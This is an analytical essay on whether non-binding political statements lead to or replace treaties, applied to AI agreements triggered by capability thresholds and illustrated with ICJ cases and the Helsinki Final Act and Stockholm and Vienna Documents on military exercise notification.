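# Non-binding political statements as steps toward triggered AI agreements

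## What political statements and triggered agreements are

Governments have signed many declarations about artificial intelligence since the Bletchley summit of 2023, none of them legally binding. In September 2026, twenty-two leaders from twenty countries and the European Commission added *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The leaders asked the members of the United Nations to explore an international institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

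Very little in that clause obliges anyone to do anything. The leaders named no threshold and nobody to measure it, and they asked governments only to explore creating an institution. But while most declarations describe how governments should behave from now on, this clause describes something that should happen later, if AI reaches a certain level. A treaty with the same idea, but with a number in place of "capability thresholds" and a deadline for ministers to meet, would be an agreement whose duties take effect only after a specified event.

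We need to know what separates a promise from a legal obligation to understand how a statement like the leaders' becomes a duty of that sort, or whether governments sign such statements to avoid that duty. Lawyers have found this distinction surprisingly hard to settle.

### Promises inside and outside the law

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a treaty as "an international agreement concluded between States in written form and governed by international law". An agreement can meet this definition whatever its title and however many documents it consists of, so an exchange of letters can be a treaty.

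A political commitment is a promise between governments that they mean to keep but that creates no duty under international law. European security texts call it "politically binding". The International Law Commission, the United Nations body of lawyers that clarifies and develops international law, is now writing guidance on such promises. According to Santalova's *The 77th Session of the ILC through the Eyes of Research Assistants*, the commission provisionally defined them in 2026 as written agreements between states or international organisations that "as such" create no rights or obligations and have no other binding effect under international law. The words "as such" allow for indirect legal effects. For example, a text that binds nobody may still help a court interpret a treaty.

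*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) explains how breaking a treaty differs from breaking a political commitment. When a state breaks a treaty, the injured state has a legal claim. It can demand reparation and may respond with proportionate measures, such as withdrawing an equivalent trade concession. The state in breach has certain legal defences, but a change of preferences is not among them. When a state breaks a political commitment, the others can only reproach it and impose political consequences. Abbott and colleagues left open whether a legal obligation changes behaviour much where no court has jurisdiction over the dispute, but they thought the care governments put into wording suggests that governments believe it does.

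Much of that care goes into choosing individual words. *Engelsk traktat- og MOU-terminologi* (Aust, 2013), a list taken from the handbook *Modern Treaty Law and Practice*, pairs treaty terms with those used in memorandums of understanding, a common form of political commitment.

| In a treaty | In a political commitment |
|---|---|
| shall | will |
| agree | decide, accept, approve |
| undertake | carry out |
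| Parties | Participants, Governments |
| obligations | commitments |
| rights | benefits |
| enter into force | come into effect, come into operation |

Treaty lawyers treat the choice between "will" and "shall" as a signal of whether a text is meant to be binding, though to most readers the two words sound about equally firm. Cautious drafters also state explicitly that the text is not binding. Slides from a Council of Europe panel, *'Good' or 'bad' practices on the types of provisions*, quote an example from a memorandum between the United Kingdom and Rwanda: "This Arrangement will not be binding in International law."

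Under the commission's draft, whether a text is binding depends on what the participants intended. An express non-binding clause is only evidence of that intent, though it is "normally sufficient" to show it. Fife (2026) explained for the drafting committee in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements* that the word "normally" matters because the rest of the text may contradict the clause. For example, a procedure for settling legal disputes would be out of place in a document that creates no legal duties. Some members wanted the clause to create a presumption that the text is non-binding. Others feared that this would let governments write obligations and disown them in the same document. A missing clause does not prove that a text is binding, either. The commission does not expect proposals on the other indicators of intent until 2027.

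Governments sometimes deliberately leave it unclear whether an agreement is binding. The article *Twilight Existence of Nonbinding International Agreements* gives the Yalta and Potsdam agreements of the Second World War as examples. When governments use general language but also want to be taken seriously, readers can draw opposite conclusions about whether anyone is bound.

### A communiqué and a set of minutes

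In two disputes, judges had to decide whether an informal text was a binding agreement. In the first, Greece and Turkey disagreed over rights to the continental shelf under the Aegean Sea. Their prime ministers met in Brussels on 31 May 1975 and gave the press a joint communiqué, which they had neither signed nor initialled. In it, they said they had decided that the International Court of Justice in The Hague should resolve the dispute. Fourteen months later, Greece went to the court without Turkey. It argued that the words *décidé* and *doivent être résolus* ("decided" and "must be resolved") in the French original expressed an obligation. Turkey replied that a joint communiqué is not an agreement under international law.

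The International Court of Justice (1978), which hears disputes between states, rejected Turkey's argument about form but still ruled against Greece. The judges knew of no rule that stops a communiqué from being a binding agreement. They looked mainly at its "actual terms" and the circumstances in which the two governments drew it up, and the circumstances decided the case against Greece. Since February 1975, Turkey had said that it would go to court jointly, after talks, under a special agreement defining the issues. In Brussels the prime ministers had also moved up a meeting of experts on the shelf, which fits poorly with permission for either side to sue immediately. And in the diplomatic exchanges that followed, Greece had never treated the communiqué as sufficient grounds for suing. The court found by 12 votes to 2 that it had no jurisdiction. The ruling was narrow, since the judges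 found only that the governments had not unconditionally accepted a suit by one side, and they declined to rule on what else the communiqué might imply.

The International Court of Justice's *Maritime Delimitation and Territorial Questions between Qatar and Bahrain* (1994) reached the opposite conclusion, holding that a document headed "Minutes" was a binding agreement. Qatar and Bahrain disputed islands, shoals and a sea boundary, and the king of Saudi Arabia had been mediating since 1976. At a regional summit in Doha in December 1990, the three countries' foreign ministers signed the Minutes, which reaffirmed what the two sides had agreed before, gave the king until May 1991 to find a solution, and provided that the parties might then take the matter to the court. Qatar filed in July 1991. Bahrain's foreign minister stated that he had never thought he was committing his country to anything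 legally binding. He said that he had been ready to record a political understanding, and that Bahrain's constitution required a law before any treaty about territory could take effect.

The judges declined to consider what either minister had intended. Ordinary minutes record a discussion, but these minutes listed commitments that the governments had accepted, some for immediate application. The judges therefore held, by 15 votes to 1, that the minutes created rights and obligations. Bahrain's minister, having signed such a text, could not later say that he had meant only a political understanding. Qatar had waited six months before applying to register the document with the United Nations, but this did not help Bahrain's case. States cannot invoke an unregistered treaty before United Nations bodies, but the treaty still binds them.

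The commission says that intention decides whether a text is binding, yet the court did not rely on the minister's intention. This seems to be because the relevant intention is the one governments share and show in the text and the circumstances around it. What a signatory later reports having thought counts for little. A leader who wants to sign an AI statement without taking on a legal duty should make sure it includes a clause saying so.

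### Obligation, precision, delegation

A text's legal status is a poor guide to how much it requires of anyone. Abbott and colleagues instead proposed three scales that can vary independently. Obligation is how far a commitment binds, from an explicit denial of legal intent, through recommendations and phrases such as "endeavour to", up to an unconditional legal duty. Precision is how exactly the rule defines the conduct it requires. At the bottom of that scale, nobody can tell whether a state has complied. Delegation is how much authority outsiders have to interpret the rule, apply it or settle disputes about it, from a forum that only hosts talks to a court with binding powers.

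Here are three invented clauses. The first and third stand in ratified treaties.

- **Clause A.** "The Parties shall endeavour, with due regard to their national circumstances, to cooperate on the risks of advanced AI."
- **Clause B.** "Each Participant will send the others the full test report within 72 hours of learning that an AI system on its territory has passed the research test in Annex 1. This text is not binding under international law."
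- **Clause C.** "Each Party shall halt all training runs above the limit in Annex 1 once the Inspection Panel finds that an AI system has passed the research test, and shall not resume them until the Panel so permits."

| | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clause A | Binding in form, weak in content | Low | None |
| Clause B | None in law | High | None |
| Clause C | High | High | High |

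Clause B requires more than Clause A, even though it is not law. A government that sent one official to one workshop a year could probably claim to have "endeavoured" under Clause A. Under Clause B, a report that arrives on the fifth day is late, and every other participant can see that.

Many real treaties contain clauses like A. Members of the International Monetary Fund must "endeavor" to adopt certain economic policies, with due regard to their circumstances. In Article VI of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, the parties promised to negotiate in good faith about disarmament. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer contains binding duties, most of them in general or merely encouraging language. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, by contrast, was a political commitment, and Abbott and colleagues rated it moderately precise. The ozone agreement later hardened, meaning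 it rose on at least one of the scales, when the Montreal Protocol of 1987 added exact rules. A commitment can harden in this way without becoming a treaty.

An exact rule is not always a demanding one, though. Abbott and colleagues illustrate this with drivers who normally do 50 miles an hour. They may drop to 40 if told to "drive slowly", while a speed limit of 55 changes nothing. Similarly, a duty to report every training run a thousand times larger than anything a company plans would be exact, but the company would have nothing to report. How much a clause demands has to be judged separately from the three scales.

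Vagueness also does more damage in agreements between states than in domestic law. A legislature can forbid reckless driving and leave the courts to decide what counts as reckless. Between states there is usually no such court, so the governments that a vague rule is meant to restrain end up interpreting it themselves. The phrase "capability thresholds" is vague in this way, and it will have a definite meaning only when somebody has the authority to define it.

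### Triggers

A trigger is a stated event or measurement that brings a duty into effect. A triggered agreement is one whose main duties stay inactive until the trigger occurs. Governments negotiate, sign and ratify it in advance.

The Doha minutes worked a little like this, with the simplest possible trigger, a date. Until May 1991 the dispute could not go to court, and afterwards it could. Nobody can argue about whether May has arrived. (Qatar and Bahrain still managed to argue about what the date had opened up, since Bahrain held that the two had to file together.)

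Most proposals for AI agreements use training compute, the number of arithmetical operations that go into training a model. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews these proposals and finds suggested thresholds for international regulation ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. The European Union's AI Act treats general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as posing systemic risk. Inspectors can count compute, but it is an indirect measure of what a model can do, and it becomes less reliable as better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations. Heim and Koessler, whose work the review covers, propose that officials revise the threshold as often as every couple of months.

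An AI research automation milestone would tie the trigger directly to what AI systems can do. It is a stated level at which they do AI research and development without human help. Such a milestone worries governments because AI that can do this work can help build its own successor, which may be better at the same work, so progress could speed up while people follow less and less of it. In the September call, the leaders cited warnings that development could outpace the ability to manage its risks. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025, as Scholefield and colleagues note, lists AI development among the capabilities associated with loss of human control. Treaty talks often take years, so a government that expects events to move faster has a reason to settle the duty beforehand.

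A capability milestone is much harder to assess than a count of operations. Scholefield and colleagues describe the testing of AI capabilities as an immature science, in which rewording a test question can noticeably change the result. An arbiter, either a person or a body, therefore has to rule on whether the milestone has been met. The choice of arbiter affects obligation as much as delegation.

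Abbott and colleagues place conditional duties below unconditional ones on the scale of obligation. Their example is the United Nations climate convention, whose parties must act on greenhouse gases only after considering their own national priorities. Most arms control agreements also contain something like a trigger in reverse, which lets a state withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. In both cases the duty is softer because the state itself judges whether the condition is met. A condition that someone else judges need not soften the duty, which does not apply until the condition is found to be met and then applies in full. If Clause C had no panel and each government decided for itself whether a system had passed the test, the clause would be considerably closer to Clause A.

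### Notify, consult, restrain

Governments also have to choose what the trigger sets off. The mildest option is a duty to notify the other governments that the event has occurred, as in Clause B. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI contained a similar domestic rule, a reporting requirement for developers training models with more than 10²⁶ operations. A government that notifies the others gives up some secrecy and perhaps some commercial advantage, but its research can continue. The weakness of this option is that a failure to notify is hard to detect, because the state with the duty will often be the first to know that the trigger has occurred, and possibly the only one for a time.

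A duty to consult obliges governments to meet and talk, but not to agree on anything. The September call's "convene" amounts to such a duty. Abbott and colleagues point out that numerous agreements require states to "consult" without laying down any procedure, which gives governments wide discretion over what to do. Drafters can tighten this, and may not need a whole treaty to do so. Santalova mentions the Jeddah Amendment to the Djibouti Code of Conduct, a text on piracy that is expressly non-binding except for a single provision on consultations. Mathias Forteau, who leads the commission's work on the subject, had written that any such provision automatically turns the text into a treaty. After members raised examples like this one, he undertook to treat them as exceptional cases. If such mixed texts are legally sound, governments could sign a political statement on AI in which only the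 promise to meet after a trigger is legally binding.

A duty to restrain obliges a government to stop something or keep it within limits. Clause C is one, and Scholefield and colleagues found several in the proposals they reviewed. A draft treaty by Tolga Bilge would prohibit training above 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations outright. A framework convention proposed by Cass-Beggs and colleagues would forbid development past a level of "unacceptable risk" until adequate means of safety and control exist. Scholefield and colleagues' own proposal would let an international network of AI safety institutes pause development when audits show unacceptable risks. States give up far more by restraining themselves than by giving notice or holding talks, and the state nearest the milestone gives up the most. Its rivals will want proof that it has stopped before they do the same.

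## The arguments that a statement leads to a treaty or replaces one

Leading states would give up so much by accepting a duty to restrain AI research that they will probably sign a statement about it well before they sign a treaty, if they ever sign one. Researchers disagree about whether such a statement is a stepping stone, which makes a later binding agreement more likely than it would have been without the statement, or a substitute, which makes one less likely. Both definitions compare what happened with what would have happened if governments had never signed the statement, which nobody can observe. A statement that no treaty followed was therefore not necessarily a substitute, because a treaty may never have been possible.

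### How a statement could lead to a treaty

The stepping-stone argument starts from the fact that statements are easy to agree on. Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard vs. Soft Law*, reviewed the research on "soft law", which they define as any rule that is weak on obligation, precision or delegation. Defenders of soft law point out that officials can negotiate it more quickly, that it intrudes less on sovereignty, and that governments can adjust it as they learn. A non-binding text can also avoid slow domestic approval, such as a US Senate vote. Abbott and Snidal (2009), in *Pathways to international cooperation*, expected governments to prefer soft law where there are many parties, the facts are uncertain, ratification is difficult and the issue is politically charged. All four conditions apply to AI research automation.

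Negotiators may agree on a text easily because they have taken out everything difficult. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) gives the example of the Mediterranean Plan, an anti-pollution programme. Its members reached consensus by removing every meaningful restriction on dumping, and pollution went up.

Soft law can also become difficult to negotiate. The Codex Alimentarius Commission sets non-binding international food standards. Shaffer and Pollack found that its work grew more contentious because governments worried about how the World Trade Organization (WTO) would use those standards in binding trade disputes. This is a problem for the stepping-stone argument as a whole, because governments agree to statements easily when they expect little to follow. If they thought a statement on AI thresholds was likely to become a treaty,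 they would presumably fight over it as hard as over the treaty itself.

The second premise is that taking part changes the participants. Officials meet, exchange reports and learn whom to call in other governments, and some gain a professional stake in the process. Several scholars in Shaffer and Pollack's review, including David Trubek, think that peer review and the exchange of good practice build trust, and that non-binding standards can become binding once governments are less uncertain and closer to consensus. The most valuable result may be information. Raustiala (2010) writes in *Information and International Agreements* that a lack of information about how well states perform is often a major barrier to cooperation.

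However, signing a statement of principles does not in itself produce information, so the premise holds only for texts that arrange for someone to write reports and someone else to read them. The officials' stake can also work against a treaty, because people whose jobs depend on an annual summit have a reason to keep it going. Governments may also learn things that make them less willing to be bound. As long as nobody knows which country will automate AI research first, every government has some reason to want a rule that restrains whoever does, but a government that discovers it is well ahead may lose interest in that rule.

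The final premise is that all this makes a binding text more likely. Abbott and Snidal describe three pathways to one. Governments can sign a general framework treaty and add detail later, start with a few members and admit more, or begin with a non-binding text and turn it into a binding one, and they can combine the three. Only the last pathway begins with a political statement, and describing a pathway doesn't show how often governments complete it. A government that prefers the statement has no reason to go on to a treaty, and Abbott and Snidal wrote in earlier work, which Shaffer and Pollack quote, that soft law is sometimes a "way station" to harder law but is often preferable on its own terms.

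### How a statement could take a treaty's place

The argument that a statement replaces a treaty is about domestic politics. Leaders want credit for acting on a problem that worries voters. A summit declaration earns them that credit while requiring them to give up very little, and once they have it, the pressure for a treaty falls.

Downs and colleagues describe similar motives in trade policy. They argue that leaders set the penalties for breaking the rules high enough to prevent constant cheating, but low enough that they can still cheat when a domestic industry gives them enough reason to. A leader who thinks this way would choose an AI statement over an AI treaty even if the treaty were better for the country. But a government with no frontier developer of its own gives up little by accepting restraint, so it may sincerely want a treaty and sign a statement because the leading states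 will accept nothing more.

Whether a government can earn credit for a statement while committing to little depends on the audience. The political scientist Charles Lipson argued in 1991, in a line that Shaffer and Pollack quote, that breaking an agreement does more damage to a government's reputation the more formal and public the agreement is. An audience that understood this would give less credit for a promise that a government could break with less damage. Hathaway's *Nonbinding International Agreements* lists signalling among the reasons negotiators might choose binding form, so governments seem to think that some audiences understand the difference. Most voters probably can't tell binding from non-binding texts, but journalists and campaign groups can, and they can explain it to voters.

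The claim that pressure then falls is the hardest to establish. Pressure might well rise, because critics can quote a published promise when a government fails to keep it. The failure to agree a treaty can also come before the statement. John Kirton and Michael Trebilcock, again in Shaffer and Pollack's review, found that governments tend to create soft law when negotiations for hard law have already failed. In such cases the statement did not cause the failure, although it could still discourage the next attempt.

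The overall trend in the United States is consistent with substitution but does not establish it. Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway (2023), in *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements*, conclude that non-binding agreements increasingly overshadow the country's binding ones, and that many of its most consequential recent agreements have been wholly or largely non-binding. We would see the same trend if binding agreements had become harder to approve for unrelated reasons and officials had used non-binding ones to save what cooperation they could.

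### Promising what one would do anyway

Both arguments assume that the statement has some content that a treaty could build on or that leaders could offer instead of a treaty. Downs and colleagues give a reason to doubt this. Their evidence comes from treaties, which one would expect to have more content than declarations.

Downs and colleagues were responding to scholars who had noticed that states mostly comply with their treaties despite very little enforcement, and had concluded that enforcement hardly matters. They compare this to a school board member who wants to know whether cutting music budgets does any harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras now rehearse 75 percent less, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. She counts about the same small number of mistakes in both and decides that rehearsals are useless. She has overlooked that an orchestra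 short of practice picks easier pieces. Governments likewise choose which treaties to sign, and they rarely spend years negotiating one they expect to break.

Agreements should therefore be judged by what Downs and colleagues call depth, meaning how far they require states to depart from what they would have done otherwise. A simple model shows why depth is difficult to achieve. Without a treaty, two countries each charge tariffs of 100 percent. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each gains more in the short run by cheating while the other complies, and this temptation grows faster than the treaty's benefits as the cuts get deeper. The only deterrent is the threat that the other country will raise its own tariffs again. With an interest rate of 5 percent, two periods of such punishment are enough to sustain a tariff cut of 5 percent. Even the threat of permanent punishment cannot sustain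 a cut of more than about 37 percent.

They often considered real treaties shallow as well. SALT II, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, allowed the number of weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. They also cite research concluding that the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer largely formalized cuts that polluters were already prepared to make.

If this is right, we can learn very little from a government's good record of keeping promises in AI declarations, because it may have planned to do those things anyway. The record doesn't show whether the government would halt a training run that its rivals might continue. Reproach, the usual penalty for breaking a political commitment, is a weak deterrent.

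The model is limited because it describes tariffs. In addition, a few deep arms agreements from the late Cold War and the following years lacked enforcement provisions. Downs and colleagues suspect that this cooperation owed more to the transformation of the Soviet Union than to the treaties themselves. They concede that changes in technology, prices and ideas have produced more cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined. A change in how governments see AI could therefore make a deep agreement possible without strong penalties, but a declaration would deserve credit only if it helped bring about that change.

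### Promising more because less is binding

Guzman finds it puzzling that governments so often weaken their commitments by choosing non-binding forms and leaving out monitoring, even though they already struggle to make their promises to each other credible. *International Soft Law* (Guzman and Meyer, 2010) gives one explanation, which is that the parties lose less when a soft rule is violated and can change the rule more easily later.

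Some defenders of soft law argue, in Shaffer and Pollack's summary, that governments can be more ambitious when they do not have to worry about enforcement. Non-binding form might then be an advantage for AI, because the same governments might accept a full halt triggered at a low threshold in a political text, but only a duty to notify triggered at a high threshold in a treaty.

Kal Raustiala's distinction between compliance and effectiveness helps here. Compliance means that behaviour matches the rule, while effectiveness means that the rule changed the behaviour. Suppose that one group of states signs a treaty to cut a pollutant by 10 percent and does exactly that, while a similar group pledges 50 percent and manages 30. The second group has broken its promise and cut three times as much. (Whether either text caused the cuts is a further question.)

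*Raustiala on How International Law Works* (2008) discusses Guzman's view that legal form is only one way of showing commitment. On that view, Raustiala writes, making an agreement binding is like writing it on special red paper that everyone takes to mean the promise is really serious. Governments can also show they are serious through the agreement's design or by staking their reputations in other ways, so the overall level of commitment matters more than legal form. Raustiala agrees "to some degree" and notes that he made similar claims about treaty design in 2005.

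Bernauer's *On Commitment Levels and Compliance Mechanisms* examined which countries join treaties. Countries did not appear to avoid treaties that require deeper cooperation, and most dispute settlement mechanisms made them more likely to join. This counts against the optimistic view of soft law, which holds that binding form deters governments from making ambitious promises. The evidence is not decisive, because negotiators may have removed off-putting clauses before opening the treaties for signature.

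### When governments disagree about who gains

Shaffer and Pollack complain that nearly everyone in this debate treats soft and hard law either as alternatives or as partners. Each state often wants a deal on its own terms, whereas theories of cooperation usually assume that states want the same deal and mainly fear that others will cheat. A government that dislikes an existing rule can sponsor a new text in a friendlier forum to weaken that rule.

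They illustrate this with a dispute over films. In the negotiations that created the WTO, the European Union wanted an exception for culture and the United States wanted open markets. Neither got all it wanted, and European governments then took the matter to other organizations. In 2000 they adopted a non-binding declaration on cultural diversity at the Council of Europe, and in 2001 UNESCO, the United Nations cultural agency, adopted another. UNESCO adopted a binding convention in 2005, with 148 countries in favor and the United States and Israel opposed.

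A statement can evidently lead to a treaty that does not restrain its parties. Here a convention followed the declaration within five years, which is a stepping-stone success if judged only by the sequence of texts. But Shaffer and Pollack call the result soft law masquerading as a convention. It affirms the parties' right to protect their cultural industries, imposes no real obligations, and lets parties opt out of a conciliation procedure that is non-binding anyway. Its main purpose was to counter the trade rules.

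Shaffer and Pollack expect soft and hard law to reinforce each other when powerful states agree on a policy and to work against each other when they disagree. A trigger for AI agreements could easily divide those states, because where governments set it determines whose developers have to stop first. A state at the frontier and a state two years behind would have reasons to sponsor different declarations, and each could present its own as the first step toward a treaty.

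### What a substitute costs

A statement can be worth signing even if it makes a treaty less likely. In an example with invented numbers, a statement is worth 10 and a triggered treaty is worth 100. Without the statement, the treaty has a 20 percent chance, so waiting for it is worth 0.20 × 100 = 20. If signing the statement cuts that chance to 15 percent, signing is worth 10 + 0.15 × 100 = 25, which is better than waiting. The two options are equal if the chance falls to 10 percent, and below that governments should wait.

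In general, signing is better as long as the chance lost is smaller than the statement's value divided by the treaty's value, here 10/100, or ten percentage points. The answer is sensitive to what the statement is worth:

| Value of the statement | Signing, with the treaty at 15% | Waiting, with the treaty at 20% | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25 | 20 | Sign |
| 5 | 20 | 20 | Equal |
| 1 | 16 | 20 | Wait |

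This is why the argument of Downs and colleagues matters so much. If a statement only records what governments would do anyway, it is worth close to nothing, and almost any loss in the treaty's chances outweighs it. The treaty's value matters too. If the treaty is worth 1,000, lowering its chances by five percentage points loses 50, far more than the 10 the statement adds. Someone who thinks only a treaty can prevent a catastrophe should therefore worry more about substitution than someone who thinks a treaty would merely be useful.

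The example assumes that the treaty's content stays the same whether or not governments sign the statement first. But governments might copy the statement's vague language into the treaty, and the treaty would then be worth less than 100 when it arrived.

### Why a list of successes proves little

A list of past statements that treaties followed proves little about how statements change the odds of a treaty, partly because people forget the statements that no treaty followed. If governments signed 200 statements and treaties followed ten of them, someone who studied only those ten would find a treaty every time, although the true rate was 5 percent. Even the 5 percent rate would not show whether the statements helped, unless we also knew how often governments reached treaties on similar issues without signing a statement first.

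Improving relations between rivals can also make it hard to tell whether a declaration led to a treaty. If two hostile governments begin to trust each other, sign a declaration, and sign a treaty three years later, the new trust may have produced both documents. They might then have reached the treaty just as soon without the declaration.

Shaffer and Pollack suggest that research on soft law turning into hard law has a selection bias, because much of it draws on cases in which the United States and the European Union already agreed. Broad definitions of soft law also inflate the number of cases in which it appears to have become binding. Shaffer and Pollack list ozone protection among the cases that began with soft law, but it began with a vague treaty, so it isn't evidence that non-binding statements become binding.

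Statistical research offers limited help in deciding whether statements lead to treaties or replace them. Koremenos (2011) knew of no systematic test of Lipson's or Downs and Rocke's ideas about when governments should keep cooperation informal. Large datasets tend to start from treaties, as Raustiala's collection of nearly 200 does, and a sample of only treaties leaves out statements that never became treaties.

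A better study would list every statement that governments signed in a given field and period, record what followed each one, and compare the results with similar issues on which they signed nothing. Even then, it would be hard to rule out that improved relations between the governments led to both the statement and the treaty. Lists of statements that didn't lead to treaties call for the same caution, because those statements may have been the most that governments could agree on.

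### Five signs

Without good statistics, we have to look closely at individual texts. Five signs, drawn from the arguments above, make it more plausible that a statement will lead to a treaty. No study has validated this working test, and a text with four of the signs is not twice as promising as a text with two.

The first sign is a mandate to negotiate by a set date. If governments say they will open treaty talks by a certain month, everyone can see whether they did, and a leader who has already taken credit for the statement is still expected to start the talks. But the talks can start on time and produce no agreement. Even a legally binding promise to negotiate, such as the one on disarmament in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, doesn't commit anyone to a result.

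Numbers are the second sign, because outsiders can use them to check whether a government has done what it said. There is some statistical evidence that being specific matters. Conte Grand matched pollution measurements from 1979 to 1990 with treaties on shared waters and found that more specific treaties had a greater effect on water quality in international rivers. These were treaties rather than political statements, though, and neighbours who already wanted a clean river may have found it easier to write specific rules. Governments can also pick a number they can meet without changing anything.

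The third sign is checking, meaning that outsiders can find out whether a government kept its word. Downs and colleagues describe how checking changed the rules on oil pollution from tankers. Until 1978, governments limited how much oil a ship could discharge at sea, and discharges ran at several times the legal limit. Governments then required separate ballast tanks, which are much easier to inspect, and port authorities could detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect. The detentions mattered as well as the inspections, which suggests that checking achieves little if nobody acts on what the inspectors find.

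The fourth sign is that the states that matter most have signed the statement. For AI research automation, these are the states whose developers are closest to the milestone. Shaffer and Pollack cite Daniel Drezner's claim that agreement among the great powers is both necessary and sufficient for effective global regulation. That is probably too strong, but a statement signed by a hundred states without the leading AI states would still restrain very little AI research. However, powerful states can demand vague language in return for signing. When the United States and the European Union disagreed about how to treat dominant companies, the international network of competition authorities produced only very general recommendations on the subject. The leading states may also have changed by the time the trigger occurs.

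The fifth sign, later reuse of the statement's wording in binding law, is the only one that nobody can check on the day of signing. It is also the closest thing to direct evidence of influence, since it suggests that the law's drafters worked from the statement. But they may have taken the words from an older text that the statement also copied. Wording can also carry over into binding law without any obligation attached, as the language of cultural diversity did in the UNESCO convention.

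## From the Helsinki Final Act to the Vienna Document

European governments have been announcing their larger military exercises to one another since 1975. They revised the rules several times over the following decades, and because each version contains numbers, we can see fairly precisely whether this political commitment became stricter. During the Cold War, NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact each feared that the other would disguise preparations for an attack as an exercise, and advance notice was meant to reduce that fear. Such notice is a confidence-building measure, an agreed exchange of information, notice or observation that lowers the fear of attack or accident.

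The rules became exact and checkable, but governments never turned them into a treaty. In 1990 they concluded a treaty on military forces in Europe, but it limited weapons and came from separate negotiations.

### Helsinki, 1975

The Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE) brought together the United States, Canada and every European state except Albania. Leaders of the 35 countries signed its *Final Act* (1975) in Helsinki on 1 August 1975. Among other things, they promised to notify all the others at least 21 days before any manoeuvre of more than 25,000 troops, and to give its purpose, size, area and dates. The 25,000 figure is a trigger, because the promise to notify would not apply to an exercise with 24,000 troops but would apply to one with 26,000.

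The duty was weak in most other ways. The signatories wrote that it "rests upon a voluntary basis". A government holding a manoeuvre decided whether to invite observers, how many, and on what conditions. Nobody had a right to check what it had announced. The Soviet Union had to announce only manoeuvres within 250 kilometres of its border with another European state. A government that arranged a manoeuvre at short notice had only to tell the others at the earliest opportunity.

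The signatories also made clear that the text was not legally binding by declaring it "not eligible for registration" under Article 102 of the United Nations Charter, which requires states to register their treaties. They still asked Finland to send it to the United Nations for circulation to every member, because they wanted other governments to take it seriously.

An American paper in the Ford Library described the conference's notification and observer measures as "modest but significant" and noted that the smaller European countries had urged them. Those countries presumably had few exercises large enough to announce, so they could learn about their neighbours' armies while disclosing little about their own.

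### The Madrid mandate

The Final Act scheduled a follow-up meeting in Belgrade for 1977 but did not commit anyone to negotiate stricter measures. The second follow-up meeting, which opened in Madrid in November 1980, produced that commitment. The U.S. Helsinki Commission's *Madrid CSCE Review Meeting* (1983) describes nearly three years of difficult and often acrimonious talks. They ended on 9 September 1983, during the crisis that began when the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner.

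Even so, the governments agreed on a detailed mandate. The CSCE's *Concluding Document of the Madrid Meeting 1980* (1983) scheduled a new conference to open in Stockholm on 17 January 1984. The conference would negotiate measures that were militarily significant and politically binding, came with adequate verification, and covered the whole of Europe. Covering the whole of Europe meant that the Soviet Union had to accept rules for all its territory as far as the Ural Mountains, instead of a strip along its border. The governments also set 4 November 1986 as the date they would meet in Vienna to assess the results.

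The requirement that the measures be "politically binding" made them a stronger obligation than the Helsinki measures, which governments had described as voluntary. But it also meant that governments had chosen a form that was not legally binding before the talks began.

### Stockholm, 1986

Seven days after the conference opened, NATO's members proposed a package that included 45 days' notice, lower thresholds and on-site inspection. According to the history printed with the U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1986), the delegates then argued for eighteen months over the conference's purpose. The Soviet Union and its allies wanted a largely declaratory text, while NATO wanted concrete measures. It was not clear that a substantial agreement was possible until late summer 1986, when the Soviet Union indicated that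 it would accept inspections.

The Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved* reported that the size of the trigger was the main East-West issue in the last three days of the conference. NATO accepted higher figures than it had wanted, and the Soviet side came down slightly. The conference was due to end on 19 September, so the delegates stopped the clock that evening and finished on the 22nd. *Accord at Stockholm*, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, described the result as the first arms control agreement since SALT II.

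Larger exercises now brought heavier duties:

- At 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, a government had to give 42 days' notice.
- At 17,000 troops, it also had to invite observers from every other participating state.
- Above 40,000 troops, it could not hold the exercise unless it had listed it in a calendar sent out by 15 November of the previous year.
- Above 75,000 troops, it had to announce the exercise a further year ahead.

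A government that doubted another's compliance could demand an inspection. The other government had to agree within 24 hours of the request and let the inspectors into the country within 36 hours. A team of up to four could then spend 48 hours examining the area from the ground, the air or both. The host could dispute the reasons for the request but could not delay the visit on those grounds. It could keep inspectors out of sensitive sites, and no country had to accept more than three inspections a year.

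These rules worked partly because troops and tanks are easy to count, and partly because governments plan large exercises far enough ahead to know 42 days in advance roughly how many soldiers they will send. An AI developer may not know that a system can automate research until after training and testing it, so a duty to give 42 days' notice of that milestone would often be impossible to meet. Requiring notice of a planned training run would be closer to the European rule.

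The negotiators left a large gap for exercises that commanders called without warning their own troops. A government had to notify the others only when such an exercise began, and had to invite observers only if it lasted more than 72 hours. Armies need to test their readiness by surprise, but the exemption also lets a government assemble a large force without advance notice and call it a drill.

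The Stockholm Document reads in places like a treaty. It gives each state "the right" to inspect, limits what a state is "obliged" to accept, and provides that the measures will "come into force" on 1 January 1987. The sentence that sets this date also calls the measures "politically binding". Without those two words, a court that read the text as the International Court of Justice read the Doha Minutes might well have found legal obligations in it.

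### The Vienna Documents, 1990 to 2011

The CSCE's *Vienna Document of the Negotiations on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1990) kept the existing triggers for notification. It mainly added a yearly exchange of data on forces, weapons and budgets, and a procedure for questioning unusual military activities. It also required two years' notice of any exercise above 40,000 troops, down from 75,000 under the Stockholm rule.

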